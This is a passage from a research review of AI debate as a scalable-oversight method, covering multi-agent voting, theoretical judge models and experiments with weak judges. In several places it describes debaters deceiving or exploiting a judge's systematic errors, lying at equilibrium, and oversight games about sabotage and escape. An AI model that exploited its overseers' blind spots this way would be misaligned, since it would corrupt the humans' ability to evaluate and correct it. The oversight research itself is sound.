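A verifier can learn this way only if the developer knows the correct answers, and debate is meant for questions where the developer doesn't. Developers would have to train the verifier on questions they can check and hope that it also works on harder ones. With debate, they can train the debaters directly on the harder questions, although the judge's mistakes then also affect what the debaters learn.

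### Debate without a judge

The phrase "multi-agent debate" usually refers to a different method, in which models of equal ability discuss a question to improve their answers. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2023 paper by Du and others. Several copies of a model answer a question independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a majority vote usually decides the final answer. Nobody trains the models for this or rewards them for winning.

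Voting alone may explain most of the benefit. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks, then compared a vote on their first answers with nine versions of debate. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Worst version of debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
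| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting also needs only five answers, whereas two rounds of debate in which all five copies revise their answers need fifteen. But voting's advantage over debate with Qwen came from a single arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99 per cent and the best version of debate scored 84. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2 per cent and the version of debate with the best overall score averaged 73.4. With Llama, voting stayed about two points ahead even without the arithmetic test.

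Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of how the copies change their minds. Suppose each copy's belief is like a bag with three tokens for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. It reads five answers, including its own, and adds a matching token for each. On average, three of the five are correct, which makes six correct tokens out of ten, or 60 per cent. Individual copies may become more or less accurate, but the average doesn't change. By contrast, a majority vote among the five copies before any discussion is right 68 per cent of the time.

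In this model, a copy counts the other answers without assessing the reasons for them. If models could recognise a good argument, they would give correct answers more weight, and discussion would help on average. Choi and colleagues improved the results by changing the procedure to give correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared five debate methods with simpler techniques on nine benchmarks and four models, allowing about six model calls per debate. Each debate method significantly beat a single model told to think step by step in no more than 20 per cent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, a vote among several step-by-step answers beat all five debate methods on five of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible. Debate had often looked better in earlier papers because they compared it with a model that answers without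 reasoning first. Against that baseline, the debate methods won 34 of 45 comparisons using GPT-4o-mini.

One debate method did outperform step-by-step reasoning on a programming test, scoring 86 per cent against 78 per cent. All five methods also improved when the researchers drew each answer from a randomly chosen model instead of using one throughout, perhaps because different models make different mistakes. Both papers tested models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

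We can't infer much from these findings about whether debate can help a weak judge supervise stronger systems. Voting works if the correct answer is the most common one. But if training has rewarded a model for code that only looks good, five copies may all vote to approve the same faulty pull request. In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, Bob would earn a reward for finding the fault, and the judge could side with him even if every other copy disagreed. A gain in accuracy from multi-agent debate also wouldn't show that a weaker judge can tell which side is right, because these experiments have no weaker judge.

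One result on the arithmetic test does matter for debates with a model as judge. The Qwen copies often started with the correct answer and then gave it up in response to the others' answers. A vote among the copies was right 99 per cent of the time before discussion, 76 per cent after two rounds in which each copy read all the others' answers, and 67 per cent after five rounds.

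## What happens when the judge makes mistakes?

The Qwen copies talked each other out of correct answers, and a skilled debater might do the same to a human judge. Most theorems about debate barely cover this case, because they assume that the judge gets the final question right. Theorists have modelled the judge in several ways, each of which includes only some human weaknesses.

| Model of the judge | Weakness it includes | What it leaves out |
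|---|---|---|
| Fast algorithm | Limited time | Mistakes, and judgment that nobody can write as a program |
| Black box | Nobody knows the rules people judge by | Mistakes, because its answers define the truth |
| Noisy black box | People disagree and vary | Mistakes that most people share |
| Bayesian who takes evidence at face value | Limited patience, and forgetting that debaters choose what to show | Mistakes in weighing each piece of evidence |
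| Unknown function | Debaters don't know the judge's standards | Why people make mistakes, and about what |

Li and colleagues write that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgment as a black box. This is true of the protocols from complexity theory but not of the last two models in the table.

### Random and systematic errors

Repeating a judgment and taking the majority answer removes random errors only if the correct answer is the more likely one on every question. If nine reviewers each independently have an 80 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. But if 80 per cent of people wrongly believe that 91 is prime, a majority of nine people picked at random will be wrong 98 per cent of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority even more likely.

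The main guarantees still hold under random errors of this kind, because the judge can put each final question to several people. In the earlier example of 293 sensitivity-based debates, a majority vote among five people, each with a 1 per cent error rate, would cut an honest Alice's risk of rejection from about 95 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The noisy version of doubly-efficient debate allows for such variation.

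Systematic errors are harder to deal with. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible, and leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. Their theorems still hold for such an oracle, but guarantee only the conclusion that people would have reached by checking every step themselves and making the same mistakes.

Debaters can also make a judge's rare mistake affect many debates. Suppose people are wrong about one question in a thousand. If debates ended on random questions, this would affect one debate in a thousand. But if Alice can predict human answers, she will look for an argument that ends on a question people get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that in AI-generated research, optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.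 Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that human biases can lead evaluators to systematic errors, which may give debaters plenty to exploit.

Robust arguments limit the harm from a judge's mistakes. Suppose 80 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, but the judge would wrongly call ten of them flawed. In sensitivity-based debate, Alice can still win by claiming that only the other 70 support it, because her sensitivity is then 3.3, within the limit of 4. However, this means repeating the judge's ten mistakes. If she honestly claims all 80, Bob has a one in eight chance of picking a paper on which the judge will rule against her. Training would therefore reward Alice for giving some false answers about individual papers, even though her conclusion is correct. To win with a false conclusion, she would need the judge to make many more mistakes in her favour,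 unless she found another argument in which those mistakes were concentrated.

### A judge who takes evidence at face value

A judge who gets every fact right can still reach the wrong conclusion by forgetting that the debaters chose which facts to show. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey study such a judge in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They use a simple game called feature debate:

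1. The world is a list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The debaters know them all, while the judge knows only how likely each combination is.
2. The answer to the question is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the features. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns revealing one feature at a time, N each. They never lie, because the judge could check a disputed feature and penalise the liar.
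4. The judge works out the average answer across all the worlds that fit the revealed features, as if those features had come up by chance.
5. Each debater's score is the opponent's distance from the judge's estimate minus their own.

Suppose a pull request is good only if all four of its parts work, and the judge gives each part an even chance of working. All four do work, so the true answer is 1. Each debater may reveal two features. Alice answers 1 and shows that two parts work. Bob answers 0.25 and reveals two irrelevant facts about formatting. The judge still gives each of the other two parts an even chance, so the final estimate is 0.25. Bob scores 0.75 and Alice scores −0.75. Both debaters therefore do best to answer 0.25, even though the true answer is 1.

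A judge who thought about Bob's choices would do better. Bob would have shown any broken part, so his silence is evidence that all the parts work. The 2018 proposal relies on this kind of inference when it treats one path through the tree of arguments as evidence about the whole tree.

### When feature debates favour the truth

If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on no more than N, the honest debater can reveal all of them and win. With one more relevant feature, the debate can fail badly. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three switches are on, each switch has an even chance of being on, and each debater can reveal two features. If Alice reveals two switches and Bob talks about something else, the judge's estimate of the probability that the number is odd stays at 0.5. Both debaters should therefore answer 0.5, although the true answer is 0 or 1.

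The judge can also be very confident and wrong. Suppose there are five switches, each with only a 1 per cent chance of being on, but all five are on. The judge first thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the number of switches on is odd. After one debater reveals a switch that is on, the estimate rises to 96 per cent, and after a second it drops to 3 per cent. The estimate swings because the judge expects the remaining switches to be off each time.

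A dishonest debater may also stall. Suppose Bob reveals an unlikely problem with Alice's code, and the judge's estimate falls to zero. Alice then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. If she needs three turns to answer each of Bob's objections, she may run out of time before she can make her own case.

Debates work better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as when weighing the pros and cons of buying a car. Each piece then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so each debater should present their strongest evidence. But a short debate can mislead the judge if the truth rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose the odds start even, Alice has ten pieces that each double the odds in her favour, and Bob has two that each divide them by four. Given all the evidence, Alice's claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, but if each debater can present only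 two pieces, the judge will put it at 20 per cent.

| Arguments per debater | Odds for Alice's claim | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

If debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can tell how much the remaining arguments could matter. For example, if Alice's latest argument doubled the odds, her next three can raise them at most eightfold. The judge can stop once the losing side can no longer catch up.

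A debate can also come close to the truth without revealing everything if some features matter much more than others. In another version of the game, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. If the answer can vary by at most 1, the paper's proof implies that an honest debater can limit the error to 1/16 with 21 arguments.

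Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the order of speaking changes the result. If the judge's final estimate differs by 0.4 depending on who speaks first, some answer that is optimal for the debaters must be off by at least 0.2. But a debate can pass this test and still be wrong. In the example with ten weak pieces of evidence and two arguments each, the order makes no difference, but the judge's final estimate is still 20 per cent.

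The model leaves out broad claims, such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", which an opponent can attack and the judge can later hold the speaker to. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to the success of debate, so the failures in their model may overstate the problem. On the other hand, their judge starts with accurate beliefs about which worlds are likely. They suggest that later work study judges with mistaken prior beliefs.

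### Debates between rational superintelligences

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers a similar human judge with any number of debaters, all of whom know which of two answers is true. The debaters state their answers in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. Otherwise, each debater presents evidence for their own answer over many rounds. Every piece of evidence raises the judge's confidence by the same amount, except that evidence for the true answer may be slightly stronger or weaker. The judge then chooses the more convincing answer and rewards one of its supporters at random. Debaters mainly want this reward but also have a slight preference about whether the judge ends up right or wrong.

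If they all reason perfectly about what the others will do, the result depends on whether the number of debaters is even or odd:

| Number of debaters | Truth easier to support, debaters prefer the human to be wrong | Truth harder to support, debaters prefer the human to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Even | All tell the truth | All give the false answer |
| Odd | All give the false answer | All tell the truth |

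In the middle column, two debaters who disagree present the same number of pieces of evidence, so the truth wins because its evidence is slightly stronger. The second debater therefore always tells the truth. It shares the reward if the first debater also told the truth and gets all of it if the first debater lied. The first debater can foresee this, so it tells the truth as well.

With three debaters, the larger side always wins because it presents more evidence. If the first two disagree, the third decides the result and has a one in two chance of the reward either way, so its slight preference for the human being wrong leads it to choose the false answer. The second debater can predict this. If the first tells the truth, the second has a one in two chance of the reward by lying and a one in three chance by agreeing, so it lies. The first debater would therefore lose by telling the truth,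 so all three lie.

The result depends on the strength of the evidence when the number of debaters is even, and on the debaters' motives when it is odd. A single debater who preferred the human to be wrong would always mislead a human who had to accept its answer. Adding a second such debater fixes this, but adding a third brings the problem back.

This shows that a small change in the rules can reverse an equilibrium, but it is a poor guide to how many debaters to use. Sornwanee suggests choosing the number to suit the debaters and the problem, but developers would then have to know whether the debaters want the human to be right, which is one of the things they are trying to find out. The result also depends on the human in effect counting pieces of evidence. If the judge could follow an argument, one dissenter could beat two liars by pointing to a faulty line of code.

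### When debaters have to learn the judge's standards

In the complexity theorems, the debaters already know how the judge will rule. Lechner and colleagues instead treat debate as online learning, in which a learner answers a stream of questions and gets feedback after each one. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. In each round, Alice answers a new question, she and Bob argue, and they hear the verdict but are not told the correct answer. A round counts as a mistake if Alice's answer is false, even if she wins the debate.

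Suppose every debate is about the same yes-or-no question. Alice picks an answer and one of two arguments. If she uses the good argument, the judge rules correctly whatever Bob says. If she uses the bad one, the judge adopts whatever answer Bob supports. If Alice starts with the false answer and the bad argument, and Bob always agrees with her, she wins every debate and never learns that she is wrong. If Bob always contradicts her, she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before she finds the right combination.

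Both of these Bobs would lose every debate to an Alice who is always right, so their worst-case number of losses is the same. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses a debater could have avoided, and call this count regret. The number of mistakes can't exceed the two debaters' combined regret. If Alice gives a true answer with an argument that Bob can't refute, she has made no mistake and he couldn't have avoided losing. In any other round, the loser could have avoided losing.

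Even this measure doesn't always lead to learning. In another example, most questions are new, and their correct answer is always no. Alice has to guess which of two arguments will work, so in the worst case she loses half of these debates whatever she does. One special question also comes up, and the judge always rules correctly on it, whatever the arguments. Debaters who cooperate to learn from the verdicts make at most one mistake, because they say no to the ordinary questions and copy the judge's verdict on the special one. A competing Alice could toss a coin every time she hears the special question, and her worst-case regret would be no higher than if she remembered the verdict. If only the special question came up, she would keep getting it wrong half the time, however many debates there were.

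The paper overstates its result when it describes learning as impossible for the competing debaters. An Alice who remembers the verdict also has the lowest possible worst-case regret, and ordinary training would reward her for remembering. The example shows a weakness in worst-case regret as a measure more than in competition. The cooperative result also assumes that the debaters are trying to find the correct answer, but training is supposed to make them do that.

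### How far a few wrong verdicts can spread

The results about wrong verdicts are more worrying for debate. Let d be the worst-case number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can't avoid when every verdict is correct. Lechner and colleagues show that for every d there is a set of possible judges for which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

Suppose the correct answer is the same in every round. If it is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, exactly one of 40 arguments convinces the judge. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they have tried them all after 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they make ten mistakes, so d is 10. Now suppose the correct answer is yes, but the judge wrongly says no the first five times someone makes the convincing argument. The debaters have to try every argument six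 times to be sure, which takes 120 rounds and leads to 60 mistakes. A better strategy might avoid some of these mistakes, but the number would still grow in proportion to d × k. For any set of judges, the debaters have a strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average.

A few wrong answers do much less harm in ordinary online learning than in debate, because the learner normally sees the correct answer after each guess. With k wrong answers, a good learner makes about k mistakes, plus a term that grows with √(kL) and another that grows with L, where L measures how hard the task is when every answer is correct. If 1,000 of 100,000 answers are wrong and L is 10, the learner's error rate will be close to 1 per cent. Debaters with d = 10 and the same number of wrong verdicts may make on the order of 10,000 mistakes, or 10 per cent. They may do worse because they can depend on one rare exchange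 that a single wrong verdict can hide, while an ordinary learner gets useful information from almost every answer.

Wrong verdicts can do great harm even if they come at random times. In a third example, the correct answer is the same for every question, and the judge rules correctly for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Debaters who argue at random and give the answer that most past verdicts favored make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if a random third of the verdicts are always wrong, the judge gives the correct answer only ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of the time. The verdicts then carry no information about the correct answer, and the debaters are wrong half the time. More debates don't help, because these errors always favor the wrong answer.

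The d × k theorem depends on judges designed to be difficult, and nobody has shown that people resemble them. Language models also contain a good deal of information about human judgment before their first debate, so they may have less to learn from verdicts.

### Planning for mistakes that nobody has found

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a forum post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a debate rule for cases where people make systematic errors and no one knows where. Suppose people are wrong about at most 1 per cent of a large collection of questions. Before the debate, Bob marks up to 1 per cent of the collection. If the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the human answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors in any 1 per cent of the questions.

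If Alice wants to exploit the belief that 91 is prime, Bob can mark that question. But he can also mark questions that people answer correctly, so an honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of those questions. A full list of marked questions would be too long to write down, so the post suggests using a saved copy of Bob, as in cross-examination, to identify whether a question is marked. Testing the copy on random questions shows whether it marks too many.

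It is unclear which collection of questions to use. If it contains everything people are normally asked, questions about one pull request will be a tiny fraction of it. Bob could then mark every question about the pull request, and no argument about it could succeed. A commenter raised this objection with the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops. The collection could instead contain the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, which developers can observe. But these debaters may have learned to seek out human mistakes, so the error rate could be far above 1 per cent.

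The same commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate without knowing the correct answers. One suggestion was that developers could get better answers to some questions by giving teams of experts more time. Another was to raise the limit on Bob's marks until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. The person who suggested this conceded that it "isn't amazing". It sets the limit by what the system can still do, and that limit may be lower than the rate at which people are wrong.

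## Does watching a debate make a weak judge more accurate?

To measure how often judges go wrong, experimenters can use questions whose answers they already know. They keep the answers from the judge, give the debaters some advantage, and check whether a debate makes the judge more accurate. In the experiments described here, the debaters are people or models instructed to argue, and none are trained with rewards based on verdicts. The results therefore concern debate as a decision aid or a way of grading answers, not as a training method.

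### What the judge lacks, and what debate has to beat

The easiest way to give debaters an advantage over the judge is to hide a text from the judge. The debaters read a story, and the judge must answer a question about it without having read it. Other experiments use debaters who are more skilled than the judge, or a strong model as debater and a weaker one as judge. Hiding the text creates a large but unusual gap, because any judge could close it by reading the story. By contrast, the reviewer of the forty-file pull request can open every file and still miss the bug.

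The result also depends on what the experimenters compare debate with. Suppose a strong model knows the answer to 90 per cent of a set of two-option questions, and a judge who tends to trust advisers answers 60 per cent correctly without help.

| What the judge gets | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 60% |
| One adviser, whom the experimenters tell to defend the wrong answer half the time | 50% |
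| One adviser, who defends the answer it believes | 90% |
| A debate | 80% |

With the same debate, the judge is 20 points more accurate than when judging alone, 30 points more accurate than with the first kind of adviser, and 10 points less accurate than with the second.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. If the experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusts the adviser will be right only half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in three studies, including the one by Michael and colleagues, were less accurate with advisers who were assigned answers this way than with debates. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses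 its own answer, so a judge who always trusts it is exactly as accurate as the adviser.

Which comparison is fair depends on what we want to know. Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI models today, and comparing debate with it tests whether adding a second model improves on asking just one. But the developer of a much stronger system may not know whether its answers are honest, and an experiment with honest advisers doesn't test how well debate works with dishonest ones. Assigning wrong answers to an adviser imitates one that has learned to persuade whether or not it is right.

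### The early record

The first tests with people and text found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. People wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer, and readers who didn't have time to read the whole story saw both. The arguments didn't make the readers more accurate, although passages that people had picked from the story did. In a second study that year, the researchers added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

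Michael and colleagues also used human debaters, but changed several things at once. Debates could continue until the judge was ready to decide, so a liar always risked another round of criticism. The judge could ask questions and take unlimited time, but saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. Many mistakes in the consultancies happened because the adviser withheld the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can quote.

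In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. The judges still couldn't read the stories, but they could see which quotations were genuine. Debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent for model judges and from 60 to 88 per cent for human judges, compared with answering with neither the story nor a debate. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. Both debaters gained the same skill, but it apparently helped the one with the better quotations more.

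Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested whether this holds without a hidden text, using weaker models as judges and adding questions about mathematics, code, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers randomly assigned the answer the adviser argued for. Judges did better with debate than alone on the hidden stories, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though less so than in earlier work. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also point out that Khan's team found no benefit from debate over direct answering in a few trials without hidden information, but reported this only for judges that were the same model as the debaters.

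Debate's early success therefore came partly from debaters finding evidence for the judge. If the judge can't see the story, a debater who quotes the decisive sentence gives the judge most of what they need to answer. A debater has to help in some other way when the judge can already see everything, such as by showing how to check an answer.

### Critics who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this harder case with code and logic. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The two then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the problem and the solution, so no decisive information is hidden from it. The main comparison is with open consultancy,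 in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic and the judge asks no questions.

The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems. The logic tasks came from ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. In June 2026, the same researchers added olympiad-style mathematics in an updated forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

On some tasks most solutions are correct, so a judge who approves everything can look accurate. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge's handling of correct and incorrect solutions separately and averages the two. A perfect judge scores 1. With Opus as the proposer on the logic puzzles, a judge who approved every solution would be correct about 61 per cent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

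| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
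| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. In those rows, its advantage in ordinary accuracy ranged from 2.5 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair on maths to about 11 points for both pairs on logic.

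With gpt-oss on maths, the judge scored 0.75 with debate and 0.68 with consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and debate only reversed that effect. With the larger Qwen pair, about two thirds of debate's advantage on maths disappears when debate is compared with the solution alone instead of consultancy.

Debate's advantage over consultancy depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions for the larger Qwen pair on code, consultancy's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while debate's rose only from 0.83 to 0.85, so debate's advantage fell by about half. Giving the judge two independent advisers, each with its own solution, didn't produce a gain similar to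 debate's, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain that advantage.

Most of the improvement comes from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that benefited from debate in the first version of the study, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than with consultancy, and they rejected correct ones about as often. A critic can give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the code fails.

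### How good must the judge be?

The judge has to be able to use the critic's argument. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether judges who reached correct verdicts had worked through the problem themselves. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had worked through the problem in 98 per cent of the reviewed code debates. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates, where it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, also worked through the problem less often in debates. When the judges in the failing pairs did work through it, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes.

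They describe this as a capability floor, below which a judge doesn't benefit from debate. The floor depends on the task and not just on how many problems the judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles by itself but benefited greatly from the critic, while Qwen3-4B solved 52 per cent of the programming problems and gained nothing. To benefit, a judge must be able to follow an objection and test it, which may be much easier than finding a solution.

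There is also a ceiling on the judge's ability, because the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the same model as the debaters, consultancy rose to 0.81 and debate stayed at 0.84, so the gain from debate shrank from 0.14 to 0.03. In the gpt-oss pair on code, the critic was no better than the judge, so it had little to add even if the judge had taken its arguments into account. The evidence for both the floor and the ceiling comes from a handful of pairings, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis.

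A collaborative method may suit judges below the floor better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, resolve their disagreement step by step and give the judge their consensus. The weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better with the consensus than with a debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The researchers think weak judges find it easier to check a consensus than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. But the models may agree on a mistake, and the pattern appeared with only one of the two pairs of models tested. With the other pair, the judge's ability made no significant difference.

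### Is the judge checking the critic or copying it?

Full debates were no better than the critic's first message alone. In the pairs that benefited on code and logic, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A developer grading answers could therefore ask for one criticism and skip the rebuttals.

These critics could agree with a correct solution and weren't rewarded for winning, so they had no reason to lie. Their results therefore don't show that debate can do without rebuttals. In a zero-sum debate, Alice needs rebuttals to answer false accusations. Rebuttals may also matter more during training. When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters with a weakened judge in 2026, accuracy held up better with Bob's criticism than without it, and better still when Alice could answer him.

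The judges may also have trusted the critic too much. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge gave the correct verdict 88 per cent of the time when the critic was right and 47 per cent when it was wrong. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since the problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder. Still, Elasky and colleagues write that much of the gain probably comes from the critic's better judgment, which the judge may be accepting without scrutiny. The high rate of checking doesn't rule this out, because the reviewers counted it only for correct verdicts.

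If the judge mostly copies the critic, the gain lasts only as long as the critic is honest. Debate is supposed to give the critic a reason to be honest, but the critic in this experiment was honest without that incentive. Julian Michael objected in the comments that the set-up sounded more like an elaborate grader than adversarial debate. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it rewards judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. The researchers answered the macro-F1 concern with the accuracy figures above and a measure on which random guessing scores zero. They accepted his objection about the set-up, and plan to train debaters in both their own version and the zero-sum one.

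All the pairs also came from the same family of models, so the critic and the judge may share blind spots or may process each other's output unusually well. Either would make the results a poor guide to how well a human judge would do.

### People who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three short turns each. Neither had a hidden text or a tool for proving a quotation genuine. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges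 began with a false general belief about the topic.

The table shows the share who chose the true statement. The model judges in it had received no instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
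| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human result is encouraging, since these debaters had only arguments to work with. But the debate group started below chance, at 41 per cent accuracy. Guessing at random would have raised that to 50 per cent, which is about half of the gain. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve. After the arguments, the two groups were about nine points apart, which is less than the difference between their changes in accuracy.

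Confident judges were more accurate. Among people who had read a debate, including some who later discussed it in groups, 61 per cent chose the true statement. Among the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, only about a quarter of the total, 75 per cent did. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

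I don't think the table shows that people are better judges than models. Most of the models could already answer at least 84 per cent of the questions correctly, so a debate could raise their accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot. The drop for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fits the idea of a capability floor.

The researchers also tried to give models false beliefs by instruction. Under such an instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13 per cent of the time, and 8 per cent after a debate. But the model may just be following its instructions, unlike a person who refuses to change their mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also studied judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change.

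### What happens as the gap grows?

A judge who can supervise today's debaters may fail with much stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one they lose. Each model got one rating for general ability, from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings for its skill as a judge and as a debater. The debaters argued opposing sides for three rounds.

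On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a model's rating as a judge rose with its general ability, while its rating as a debater hardly changed. The results were similar for hidden stories and logic problems, but on a set of yes-or-no questions the judge rating also stayed mostly flat. A flat debater rating makes sense if both sides benefit equally from a stronger model, and it suggests that developers could gain more from improving the judge than they would lose from more persuasive debaters.

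Engels and colleagues then considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next, and every stage has to succeed. With a total gap of 400 points and the best number of stages, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time. For three other oversight games, which involved finding a hidden traitor, spotting sabotaged code and stopping a simulated escape, the estimates were between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent.

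Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate among the methods tested. But a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. Debate leads mostly because the judge has only two options, and its estimated success rate is less than two percentage points above chance. The estimate also assumes that the trends stay linear for stronger models, and that models told to deceive behave like models that have learned to deceive.

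### Free-form debate and the structured protocols

A judge's accuracy isn't enough to tell how useful a protocol would be for training. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that debate experiments don't generalise to other oversight methods, and proposes measuring how much better an AI system scores by telling the truth than by deceiving. If debate gives truthful answers an average score of 0.7 and deceptive answers 0.3, the difference is 0.4. Researchers can compare this with the difference under any other method that gives scores, including methods with no opponent.

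Nearly all the experiments so far use free-form debate, in which debaters write whatever they like for a few rounds. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this form specifically. None of the experiments above lets Bob question a saved copy of Alice, requires an agreed rule for combining subclaims, or narrows the dispute to one step for the judge to check. Elasky and colleagues say that their protocol differs from the theoretical ones and that the problem of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to it.

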